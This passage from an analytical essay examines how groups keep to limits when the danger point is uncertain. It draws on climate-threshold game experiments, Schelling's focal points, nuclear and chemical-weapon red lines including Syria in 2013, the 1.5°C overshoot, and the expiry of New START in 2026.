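| Location of the danger point | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the danger point's location weakened cooperation. Four of the 20 groups that faced it lowered the chance of disaster, to between 80% and 93%, but all four still met disaster when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, whether or not players knew the location.

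Players were also more likely to keep their pledges when they knew the danger point. In that case, 98% of them gave at least what they had pledged. When they didn't know it, they proposed higher totals but mostly gave less than they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had used their proposals to get others to contribute.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems harmless to cooperation as long as even the mild outcomes are worth paying to avoid. In the experiment, an equal share of 150 chips cost a player €6 and the smallest possible loss was €10, so paying made sense wherever the wheel stopped. In Milinski's game, cooperation collapsed when the expected loss was small. Uncertainty would probably do much more harm if some parties suspected there was no danger at all.

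Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the width of the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Their dividing line is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, 15/(1 − 0.05), or 15.8 chips. The first and last rows of this table are the 2012 results again.

| Danger point (chips) | Width | Prediction | Average total contributed | Players who kept their pledge |
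| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 0 | safe | 151 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | safe | 154 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | disaster | 117 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | disaster | 113 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | disaster | 77 | 18% |

Each row covers only ten groups, but contributions dropped sharply where the model predicted. No group facing a range of 140–160 had any chance of avoiding disaster, because even the one that contributed most bought 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible danger point.

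The groups facing 145–155 had an extra difficulty because ten players can't split 155 chips equally. About half of the players proposed a total of 160 and pledged 16 each, slightly more than they needed but easy to share. Four of the ten groups eliminated the risk, and the other six had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding disaster.

### Longer games and late warnings

Governments meet every year and can see what the others have done, so a repeated game models climate politics better than a single decision does. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) used Milinski's ten-round game and let players propose a group target at the start and again halfway through. When players knew the danger point was €120, all ten groups gave enough to avoid it. In the other 40 groups, it could be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. Four of the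 20 groups that knew the odds of each value gave at least €120, compared with one of the 20 that didn't. That one group was also the only one of the 40 to collect as much as its members had proposed.

In this game, uncertainty weakened cooperation in a different way. The possible danger points were €20 apart, so the game still had equilibria in which people contributed, at every multiple of €20 up to €120. But these equilibria often had similar payoffs, so players had several plausible stopping points instead of one. The lack of a clear focal point can apparently hurt a group even when its members still have a reason to contribute.

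Groups that gave more at the start tended to give more overall. Among the groups whose odds came from the scattered balls, the least generous contributed €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the most generous contributed €14 and €118. Groups that shared the burden equally also gave more. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early action and fairness become very important under uncertainty. That may be right, but groups that happened to contain generous people would also have started high and stayed high.

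If ignorance of the danger point is the problem, better science might solve it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a similar game in Australia. Some groups started out knowing only that the danger point was between $0 and $240, then received unexpected news halfway through.

| What the group knew | Average total contributed | Chance of avoiding disaster |
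| --- | --- | --- |
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

Only the more precise warning increased contributions significantly, and even then the rise in the chance of avoiding disaster, from 42% to 61%, could have been luck. The ten groups that received it could have eliminated the risk by giving $132, or $22 per player, but only two did. A focal point can also encourage people to stop too soon. Most of these groups stayed near $120, the middle of the range and a round $20 each, even though that total left a 50% chance of disaster.

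Real warnings may also come too late to act on, because scientists learn most about a danger point as the world approaches it, and somebody has to pay for the research. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members can pay to learn where the danger point is. Buying the information was worthwhile only if it cost much less than contributing to the common effort. When buyers shared what they learned with their group, cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk. False information reduced success, especially when it came from well-connected members, and a large enough disinformation campaign almost ended cooperation. These results come from a computer model with no human players, but they raise the possibility, which the experiments leave out, that somebody who benefits from inaction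 can create uncertainty on purpose.

### From students to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg think their results explain why governments agreed on 2°C and then pledged far too little to achieve it. The pattern looks similar, but students risking €15 differ from governments in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder.

People can cooperate against a danger they can't locate if the loss is large enough compared with the cost of avoiding it. In the worked example, suppose each party stood to lose 200 instead of 20. With the danger point anywhere between 50 and 150, one more unit would save its giver 2 on average and still cost 1. The ten parties could then sustain the full 150 units, which is more than the 100 they would give if they knew the danger point was exactly 100. Dannenberg and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Michael McBride, which similarly found that wider uncertainty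 can increase contributions when the thing at stake is valuable enough.

Having fewer parties helps for the same reason. Ten parties that lose 20 each lose 200 in total. If two parties shared that loss, each would lose 100, and a party that contributed one more unit would save exactly what the unit cost. A large country bears more of the damage from its own emissions than a small one, so it has a stronger reason to act alone.

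Delay and inequality also make cooperation harder, even when everyone knows the danger point. In one experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues review, players who missed the target risked losing a separate sum of money. 70% of groups met the target when players were due to receive that money the next day, 36% when they had to wait seven weeks, and none when it would go to planting trees for future generations. In another experiment, the success rate was 88% among equal players but 13% when the poorer players faced the greater risk. Climate change combines long delays with that kind of inequality. Barrett and Dannenberg's claim that a known danger point would make success "virtually assured" is therefore too strong, and the gap between climate goals and pledges probably has several causes.

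Students may also behave differently from people who manage a shared resource for a living. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, ran a fishing game with 256 fishers on Colombia's Caribbean coast, who played in groups of four and could talk freely. If the stock fell below 28 fish, it might start to recover much more slowly. Fishers who faced this possibility caught less, and cooperation didn't break down, even when they didn't know the odds. But they always knew that the critical number was 28. They were unsure whether falling below it would slow the recovery, which is closer to the kind of uncertainty that Barrett and Dannenberg also found did not weaken cooperation.

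### Can an agreed limit replace an unknown danger point?

If nobody can find the danger point, the parties could choose a line themselves and treat it as binding, as a city does with a speed limit. In the worked example, the danger point lies somewhere between 50 and 150. If the parties agreed to give 120 units in total, each would give 12 and still face a 30% chance of losing another 20. Each party's average loss would be 18, which is better than a certain loss of 20.

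Naming a target doesn't change anyone's incentives. Hurlstone, White and Newell told players that the average of their proposals would be the group's agreed target. When the range of possible danger points was wide, the groups pledged less than that target and then gave less than they had pledged. Public criticism doesn't seem to help much. In a 2016 experiment modelled on the Paris Agreement, Barrett and Dannenberg let players rate each other's pledges and contributions. The ratings raised proposals and pledges, but raised contributions only slightly.

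Because crossing an agreed limit may do no harm by itself, the parties have to punish violations themselves. In the worked example, a party that stopped giving its 15 units ended up 12 better off, so any penalty worth more than 12 would give it a reason to keep giving, wherever the danger point was. Barrett and Dannenberg take as their example the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, whose members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. A country that expects the others to join then has a reason to join too. Barrett and Dannenberg also mention technical standards for oil tankers, which become more worthwhile to each country as more countries adopt them.

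For an agreed limit to be credible, each party must know its own share and expect the others to notice if it falls short. It must also expect them to impose the penalty, even though trade restrictions hurt the countries that impose them. The same conditions would apply to a limit on AI capabilities, where the danger point is also unknown.

Parties also have to believe that the limit won't weaken as they approach it. In *The level of climate-change mitigation depends on how humans assess the risk*, Hagel, Milinski and Marotzke (2017) kept the €120 target but changed what happened to groups that missed it.

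| Risk of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Average total contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% for any total below €120 | 7 of 11 | €120 |
| 90% up to €80, then falling steadily to zero at €120 | 1 of 11 | €112 |
| Falling steadily from 90% at €0 to zero at €120 | 0 of 11 | €87 |

Players earned more in the two gentler versions, about €17 each compared with €12, because narrowly missing the target no longer ruined them. If harm increases gradually, a strict limit can waste effort. But Hagel and colleagues conclude that interpreting 2°C less strictly would lead to more warming. Even an uncertain danger point seems to help. Hurlstone, White and Newell cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people cooperated more with an uncertain danger point than with none.

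Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators wanted science to set the 2°C limit because a number chosen by politicians wouldn't have been credible as a danger point. The limit stays credible only as long as people believe that disaster begins there, and governments had not backed the temperature goals with national shares or penalties that could make up for a loss of credibility.

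## Bans on any use, and red lines in crises

With a total ban, nobody has to decide how much is too much. Governments have kept to such bans during wars, when they could hardly negotiate anything more complicated. Leaders also announce them in crises to warn off an opponent.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but none used it in battle against the others. Schelling discussed the reasons in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reprints. Each side held back voluntarily, and only the threat of retaliation in kind enforced the understanding. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but Schelling thought it merely gave the two sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to.

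Limited use would have been harder to settle on, because "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. Schelling's examples of possible rules included gas only against soldiers, only by defenders, only in projectiles, and only after a warning. These four conditions can be combined in 15 ways, so two sides picking a combination at random would match about 7% of the time. An army could propose such a rule only by using gas in that particular way and hoping that the enemy noticed the pattern and not just the gas. "No gas" needs no explanation, because each side can observe the other keeping to it.

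The use of gas outside Europe supports Schelling's point about retaliation. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 despite having ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Japan used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. Nazi Germany murdered vast numbers of people in gas chambers but didn't use gas against armies that had their own. So armies settled on "no gas" as the line because it was simple, but they kept to it in large part because they feared retaliation.

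Schelling thought that limits in war generally settle on differences of kind, such as a river, a national border, a type of weapon or the nationality of the troops. During the Korean War, the United States didn't bomb air bases in China, its opponents didn't attack American bases in Japan, and nobody used nuclear weapons. Within those limits the fighting was ferocious. A numerical limit, such as 200 bombing flights a day for each side, would have been very hard for the other side even to notice.

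Fix and Kimmage describe similar unwritten rules after Russia's 2022 invasion in *What If the War in Ukraine Spins Out of Control*. Russia tolerated deliveries of Western heavy weapons to Ukraine, but not Western troops. Over the next two years, Western governments repeatedly loosened their limits on weapons, sending rocket launchers, then tanks, then fighter jets and longer-range missiles, several of which they had earlier considered too provocative. They kept to the limit on troops and did not openly send combat units.

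### Eighty years without nuclear use

The line that matters is between nuclear and conventional weapons, even when they are about equally destructive. The Davy Crockett, an American nuclear weapon of the 1960s, had an explosive power of 10 or 20 tons of TNT. A conventional bomb that the United States dropped in Afghanistan in 2017 had a power of about 11 tons. Few people now remember that bomb, but firing a Davy Crockett in battle would have been one of the most important events of the century.

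No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Schelling (2005) recalled in his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

American leaders at first resisted distinguishing nuclear weapons from conventional ones. Peter Levine, summarising Schelling's lecture, writes that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained in the 1950s of a "false distinction", and that Eisenhower said the United States would treat nuclear weapons as conventional in wartime. Eisenhower also authorised commanders to use them in an emergency if they couldn't reach the president, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It*.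 But by 1964 President Johnson was saying that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon".

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, called the usual explanation for this restraint, that fear of nuclear retaliation deters leaders, "either wrong or incomplete". She argues that a taboo developed after 1945, which she defined for SGI Quarterly as a normative prohibition on using nuclear weapons. In her account, protest movements and non-nuclear countries helped to make the weapons abhorrent, until leaders came to see using them as something a civilised country doesn't do. Her later book of the same name examines American decisions about Japan in 1945, before the taboo existed, and about Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War.

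This table sets some of the best-known cases of restraint against the rival explanations.

| Case | Was nuclear retaliation a serious risk? | Other reasons for restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States in Korea, 1950–53 | Yes, from the Soviet Union, though its arsenal was small | few good targets, alarmed allies |
| United States in Vietnam | Yes, from the Soviet Union or China if the war spread | few good targets |
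| Israel against Egypt, 1973 | Possibly, from the Soviet Union | dependence on American support |
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Hardly | scattered guerrillas make poor targets |
| Britain against Argentina, 1982 | No | conventional forces were enough |
| United States against Iraq, 1991 | No | conventional forces were enough |

Fear of retaliation can't explain the last three cases, so Tannenwald is right that deterrence is an incomplete explanation. But the third column shows why those cases don't prove that a taboo influenced the decisions. Colin Powell, the top American general in 1991, wrote in his memoirs that his staff had studied nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops and found that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of weapons.

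Tannenwald acknowledges that scholars who explain restraint by self-interest can easily account for a nuclear taboo. They would say that a convention against using nuclear weapons is obviously rational, because the weapons are so destructive and there is no defence against them, and that it reflects the interests of the most powerful countries. The United States has particularly good reason to want wars to stay conventional because it has the strongest conventional forces.

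The two explanations are hard to separate because part of the self-interest comes from the norm. Using a nuclear weapon in Korea would have done serious political damage because allies and neutral countries already regarded it as different from a very large conventional bomb. A leader with no moral objection might still hold back because other people objected.

Survey evidence counts against a deeply felt taboo on using nuclear weapons, at least among Americans. The survey experiment *Atomic Aversion* asked people to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, rising to about half when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. But survey respondents don't have to deal with how other governments react.

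A focal point can hold without revulsion, as long as leaders expect that after one use, however small, others would no longer count on restraint. In November 2022, after months of Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, the G20 governments, including Russia's, declared that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Russia gave up little by agreeing, but the declaration publicly confirmed the line everybody understood to be there.

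### How opponents get around a red line

Many red lines are weaker than the one around nuclear use. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman compares three ways for an armed robber to get a man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man won't fight to get it back. The last is a fait accompli, a limited gain that someone takes without permission, hoping the opponent will give way rather than escalate.

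Altman thinks people who study crises pay too much attention to threats. As CISAC's *Red Lines and Faits Accomplis in Interstate Coercion and Crisis* (2013) summarises his approach, governments in a crisis look for things they can seize on their own without provoking a war. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that since 1918 states had gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by forcing a neighbour to cede it. Two-thirds of these seizures targeted a grey area, either an unclear stretch of border or an island lying awkwardly between two countries. Of the 36 island seizures Altman counts since 1918, only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war.

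Opponents get around red lines that are imprecise, incomplete, arbitrary or hard to verify, and Altman has studied cases of each.

In the 1960s Israel made an imprecise promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. American officials negotiating the sale of fighter jets in 1968 asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. He said that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced. Under that definition, Israel could build an arsenal without breaking its promise.

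A red line can leave gaps. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin without attacking anybody, so it stayed short of the act that Western governments were clearly ready to fight over. The blockade had a gap too, because planes could still reach the city and the Soviet Union could stop them only by firing first. American and British aircraft supplied Berlin for almost a year, and the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) saw a similar gap in American policy towards Iran, arguing that the Obama administration had singled out uranium enrichment above 90% as a decisive sign and so gave the impression that it would tolerate other work on a bomb, such as designing a warhead.

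In 1984 President Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5%. The limit was arbitrary, since a bomb normally needs about 90% and nothing changes abruptly at 5%. Pakistan exceeded it, but American aid continued until 1990.

Suppose that a defender loses 10 by punishing a breach and 1 from each small advance by the opponent. No single advance is worth punishing, but twenty of them add up to a loss of 20. To stop the advances, the defender has to respond to one step as if it included all the later ones. This is easier to justify when the step is a new kind of action, such as testing a nuclear bomb, than when it is more of the same, such as raising uranium enrichment from 5% to 6%.

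Compliance with a red line can be hard to verify. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles or organised combat forces in Cuba. Soviet ships were already secretly carrying both there, but an American spy plane did not photograph the missile sites until mid-October. The United States also greatly underestimated how many Soviet troops were in Cuba. There were about 41,000, and many of them stayed after the missiles left.

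These weaknesses aren't always why somebody crosses a line. Reagan needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and might have excused a breach of even a much clearer limit. Khrushchev had decided to send the missiles before Kennedy issued his warning. The two-thirds figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many borders and islands were grey areas to begin with, although Altman finds that seizing territory in a grey area is less likely to provoke a war.

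### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, a reporter asked President Obama about the government's chemical weapons. He replied that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would cross a red line and change his calculus. Much of the world took this as a ban on any use, though his wording seemed to allow for some. He didn't specify how much was "a whole bunch", or what he would do if Syria crossed the line.

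The first reported attacks were small. In March 2013 a chemical attack killed about 20 people at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, and the government and the rebels blamed each other. In April the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with "varying degrees of confidence", that the government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. It wanted firmer proof, which was understandable because the United States had invaded Iraq ten years earlier over weapons that didn't exist. In June it said it was highly confident, estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised the rebels military support. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could reasonably have concluded that small attacks would bring a slow and limited response.

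On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. The US government put the death toll at 1,429, while other counts were in the hundreds. UN inspectors, who were already in Damascus to investigate the earlier attacks, confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate didn't allow them to say who had fired the rockets. The United States and its allies held Assad's forces responsible, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

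Obama prepared to strike, but the British parliament voted against taking part, and on 31 August he announced that he would ask Congress for approval first. He looked likely to lose the vote. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, said that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons within a week, though Kerry didn't expect it to happen. Russia took up the idea the same day, and within a week Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and keeping such weapons, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, supervised their removal, and the last shipment left in June 2014.

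Many critics regard this as a failed threat. Assad killed hundreds of people with the weapons Obama had warned him not to use, and American forces didn't attack him. Senator John McCain argued that such weakness encouraged Russia to seize Crimea the following year. That claim is doubtful, because Russia had its own strong reasons for acting in Ukraine, and scholars disagree about whether leaders judge a threat by an opponent's behavior in earlier crises. But the red line clearly failed to deter chemical attacks.

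Others count it as a partial success, because the threat of a strike probably achieved more than a strike would have. Bombing could have damaged airfields and headquarters, but it couldn't safely have destroyed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Altman offers an explanation based on the Cuban Missile Crisis. A state that has just crossed a red line has to worry that retaliation is coming. If the other side acts quickly, during this "window of credibility", it can get concessions in return for not retaliating. In September 2013 Assad and his Russian backers couldn't be sure that Congress would refuse to authorise a strike.

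Later events support parts of both readings. From 2014 the government dropped chlorine on rebel areas. The convention bans using chlorine as a weapon but lets countries keep their stocks because the chemical has so many ordinary uses. Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war, about 90% of them after Ghouta and most with chlorine. Assad had also kept some sarin, which killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in response, and struck again with Britain and France after another attack in 2018. But no later attack killed nearly as many people as Ghouta. The agreement didn't stop chemical warfare, but it probably saved lives by removing most of the deadliest chemicals.

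Obama's red line had three of the four weaknesses Altman identifies. It was imprecise about quantity, small attacks were hard to verify, and the disarmament deal that followed left Syria with chlorine. But the boundary between chemical and conventional weapons wasn't arbitrary in Altman's sense, because armies and governments had treated it as special for most of a century. Some people objected that conventional weapons had already killed far more Syrians, which is a serious moral objection but doesn't make the boundary less clear.

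### A ban compared with a ceiling

A ban requires no negotiation over a number, whereas American and Soviet negotiators spent years arguing over how high warhead ceilings should be. It also applies equally to every country. A single confirmed case proves a breach of a ban, but an inspector who finds one warhead learns very little about whether a country has exceeded a ceiling of 1,550.

But a ban on any use can affect the parties unequally. During the Cold War, NATO refused to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because it expected to need them against larger Soviet armies. The parties also have to define what they are banning, such as "gas" or, in one proposal for AI, letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The United States used thousands of tons of tear gas in Vietnam and maintained that the Geneva Protocol didn't cover it. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that it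 did. The Chemical Weapons Convention later banned tear gas as a method of warfare but allowed police to keep using it.

Small breaches also weaken a ban more than they weaken a numerical ceiling. If one country has 1,560 warheads under a ceiling of 1,550, the other can demand a correction, and both can go on treating 1,550 as the limit. But once someone has broken a ban on gas, there is no obvious next place to stop, and the parties have to work out which amounts and which chemicals will bring a response.

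An ambiguous breach can damage a ban more than an open one. An open breach forces other governments to decide in public whether to act, but when the breach is ambiguous, each government can say that the evidence is incomplete and can see the others doing the same. The next attacker then has a precedent, although nobody agreed to relax the ban.

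## What happens when a limit is passed or expires

People still use both the 1.5°C goal and the ceiling of 1,550 warheads. The 1.5°C goal is failing, although the Paris Agreement remains in force, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. The treaty behind the warhead ceiling expired in February 2026, when the United States and Russia were, as far as outsiders can tell, still roughly within the limit.

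### Why one hot year is not a breach

The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, plus or minus 0.13°C, so even that year may have fallen slightly short of 1.5°C. The agency put 2025 at about 1.44°C. The figure for 2026 won't be final until early 2027.

The Paris Agreement doesn't specify a period for measuring warming. Scientists and governments generally apply its limit to a long-term average, usually over about 20 years, because single years also reflect natural variation. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, released extra heat into the air in 2023 and 2024. When it faded, the global temperature dropped, although greenhouse gases kept accumulating. If the limit applied to single years, the world would have broken it in 2024 and complied again in 2025.

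Each year counts for one twentieth of a 20-year average, so a 2026 temperature of 1.6°C instead of 1.4°C would raise the average by only 0.01°C.

Even a long-term average above 1.5°C wouldn't by itself put any government in breach. The temperature goal applies to all the parties together, while each government's own duties concern its pledge and its efforts to carry it out. A government can fail in those duties even when warming is only 1.3°C.

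### Dating the crossing

The IPCC dates the crossing of 1.5°C to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average warming exceeds that level, so it cannot confirm the crossing until about ten years afterwards. If human-induced warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and continues to rise by 0.27°C per decade, it will reach 1.5°C in about 2030, and the IPCC could confirm this in about 2040.

In 2023, Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office and colleagues proposed a faster method in *Nature* that combines the last ten years of measurements with a forecast for the next ten. Another option is to estimate human-induced warming directly, by removing the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun.

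| Method | What it requires | When people would know about a crossing in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-year average of measurements | measurements up to about 2040 | about 2040 |
| Ten years of measurements and ten of forecasts | a forecast up to about 2040 | about 2030 |
| Human-induced warming | a way to separate human influence from natural variation | about 2030 |

A single hot year is still useful as a warning. Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues found in 2025 that the first year above a given level of warming has usually fallen within the first 20-year period whose average reached that level. If 2024 fits this pattern, the crossing will come by about 2034.

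The choice of method matters politically because a government that preferred the IPCC's rule could say, for ten years after the limit was crossed, that nobody had confirmed the crossing. Ambiguous breaches of a ban on chemical weapons gave governments a similar excuse to wait.

### Overshoot and return

In October 2025 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the world had failed to prevent warming from passing 1.5°C in the next few years. The following month, at the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, governments agreed to try to limit the size and length of any overshoot, but they set no maximum for either.

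Courts have kept using the 1.5°C goal. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered it to set binding emissions targets in line with that goal. Such rulings concern what a government does, not the temperature itself, so they still have a basis after the world passes 1.5°C.

Governments made less progress at their next conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, where they failed to agree on the main political text, the "Antalya pact". According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they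 say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weaknesses.

In both accounts, governments argued about fossil fuels and money, not about whether 1.5°C was the right number. *COP31 ends without Antalya pact. Time to rebuild trust* (Wright, 2026) describes them as divided over how to respond to the overshoot. They also failed to agree on guidance for national pledges and on the conference's work programme for cutting emissions, the texts that come closest to being instructions for individual countries. Both go automatically onto the next conference's agenda. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035, which a single government can act on.

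### Does overshoot keep the goal alive?

The best argument for keeping 1.5°C as a target to return to is that the obvious alternative is 2°C. By the carbon budgets given earlier, an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C allows 920 Gt more CO2 than an even chance of 1.5°C, or about 22 years of current emissions. Returning to 1.5°C also requires governments to remove more CO2 than they emit, while under a 2°C goal they could stop at net zero.

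But returning below a temperature limit is very hard. Lowering the temperature by 0.1°C means removing about 220 Gt of CO2. At their present rate, the newer removal methods would take about 110,000 years to remove that much, though their use will presumably grow.

Some losses would also remain after the temperature came back below 1.5°C, as Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues argued in "Overconfidence in climate overshoot" (2024). Seas keep rising for centuries after a period of extra warmth, and extinct species don't come back. They also warned that the climate might respond more strongly to emissions than expected, and that guarding against this would require the capacity to remove several hundred additional gigatonnes of carbon dioxide.

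If the goal is judged by the temperature in 2100, the world could spend 70 years above 1.5°C without missing the goal, and nobody now in office would have to answer for the result.

The 1.5°C target will probably have failed as a limit by about 2030. It is still useful as a temperature to return to, because it gives governments a reason to keep cutting emissions after warming has passed it. Governments have not agreed on a separate limit for the overshoot. Warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C in UNEP's pathway, but that figure is a model result.

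### Keeping the numbers without the treaty

In February 2023, three years before New START expired, President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits. Russia stopped exchanging data and notifications, and the United States then did the same. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Putin's conditions for returning included an end to American support for Ukraine.

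Russia could keep the promise without removing any warheads, because it had declared 1,549 deployed warheads in September 2022, one below the ceiling. The State Department later concluded that Russia had not exceeded the limits by a large amount, but might have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. NIPP (2026), published by a think tank that favours stronger American nuclear forces, reports that the department found in 2026 that Russia had probably exceeded the main limits more than once. Without inspectors, who could have opened a missile and counted its warheads, American analysts had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

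In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty expired. He said this would work only if the United States did the same and took no steps to "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence potentials" (quoted in Atlantic Council, 2026). The second condition was vague enough to cover American missile defences, so he could have withdrawn the offer even if the United States had kept to the limits.

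President Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered it. Lewis thinks this silence offended the Russians more than a refusal would have.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had already been extended once, the most the treaty allowed, so keeping the limits would have required a new arrangement. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said the 2010 limits were "no longer relevant in 2026" because China was expanding its arsenal so quickly (NIPP, 2026). The United States might soon face two rivals with nuclear arsenals the size of its own, and of those two, New START limited only Russia.

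It is unclear what replaced the treaty. Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal by negotiators in Abu Dhabi to keep to the limits for six months. American officials denied that any informal agreement existed. Russian officials said they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) marked six months without a treaty with an article headlined, in translation, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good". Its source said that the two governments were not talking and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals. In a November declaration, Russia and its military allies still expressed regret that Putin's offer had not been put into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*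 (2026).

### What each side has deployed since

DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that neither side had visibly exceeded the old limits by late September. But an increase would now be harder to see. Kristensen and Korda (2026) point out in *World nuclear forces* that the treaty's declarations used to be a source of official figures, and that outsiders were left with estimates when it expired.

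The 2026 estimates in this table come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page updated since then. The last three rows show the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of how many more weapons each side could deploy.

| Strategic warheads | United States | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last treaty count, September 2022 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Estimated number deployed, 2026 | 1,670 | 1,796 |
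| Possible addition on land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Possible addition on submarines | 400–500 | 200–300 |
| Weapons available for bombers, including some already deployed | up to 800 | hundreds |

Estimates of both countries' deployed warheads are above the ceiling of 1,550, but they include every weapon stored at a bomber base, while the treaty counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that 1,370 American warheads are on missiles and another 300 are at bomber bases. If the United States still has the 43 deployed bombers it had in 2022, its total under the treaty's rules would be 1,370 + 43 = 1,413, which is 137 below the limit.

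The Russian figure is harder to convert, because outsiders don't know how many warheads Russia has loaded on each missile. The estimate rose from 1,718 in 2025 to 1,796 in 2026, but Kristensen and Korda say a reassessment of Russian deployments was one of the main reasons for the increase in their worldwide total. Their figures are also for January 2026, before the treaty expired, so they can't show a later build-up. In May, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimated Russia's total stockpile at about 4,400 warheads, slightly more than a year earlier.

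The United States has made several preparations to deploy more:

- In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the missile tubes that the Navy had disabled on its submarines, with work allowed from March 2026.
- Congress also ordered the Air Force to make 30 B-52 bombers nuclear-capable again, as Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, describe.
- The Air Force is ready to convert all its B-52s and to put several warheads on each land-based missile if the president orders it, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.
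- On 3 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired, the Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile with two test re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, as Air Force Materiel Command reported.

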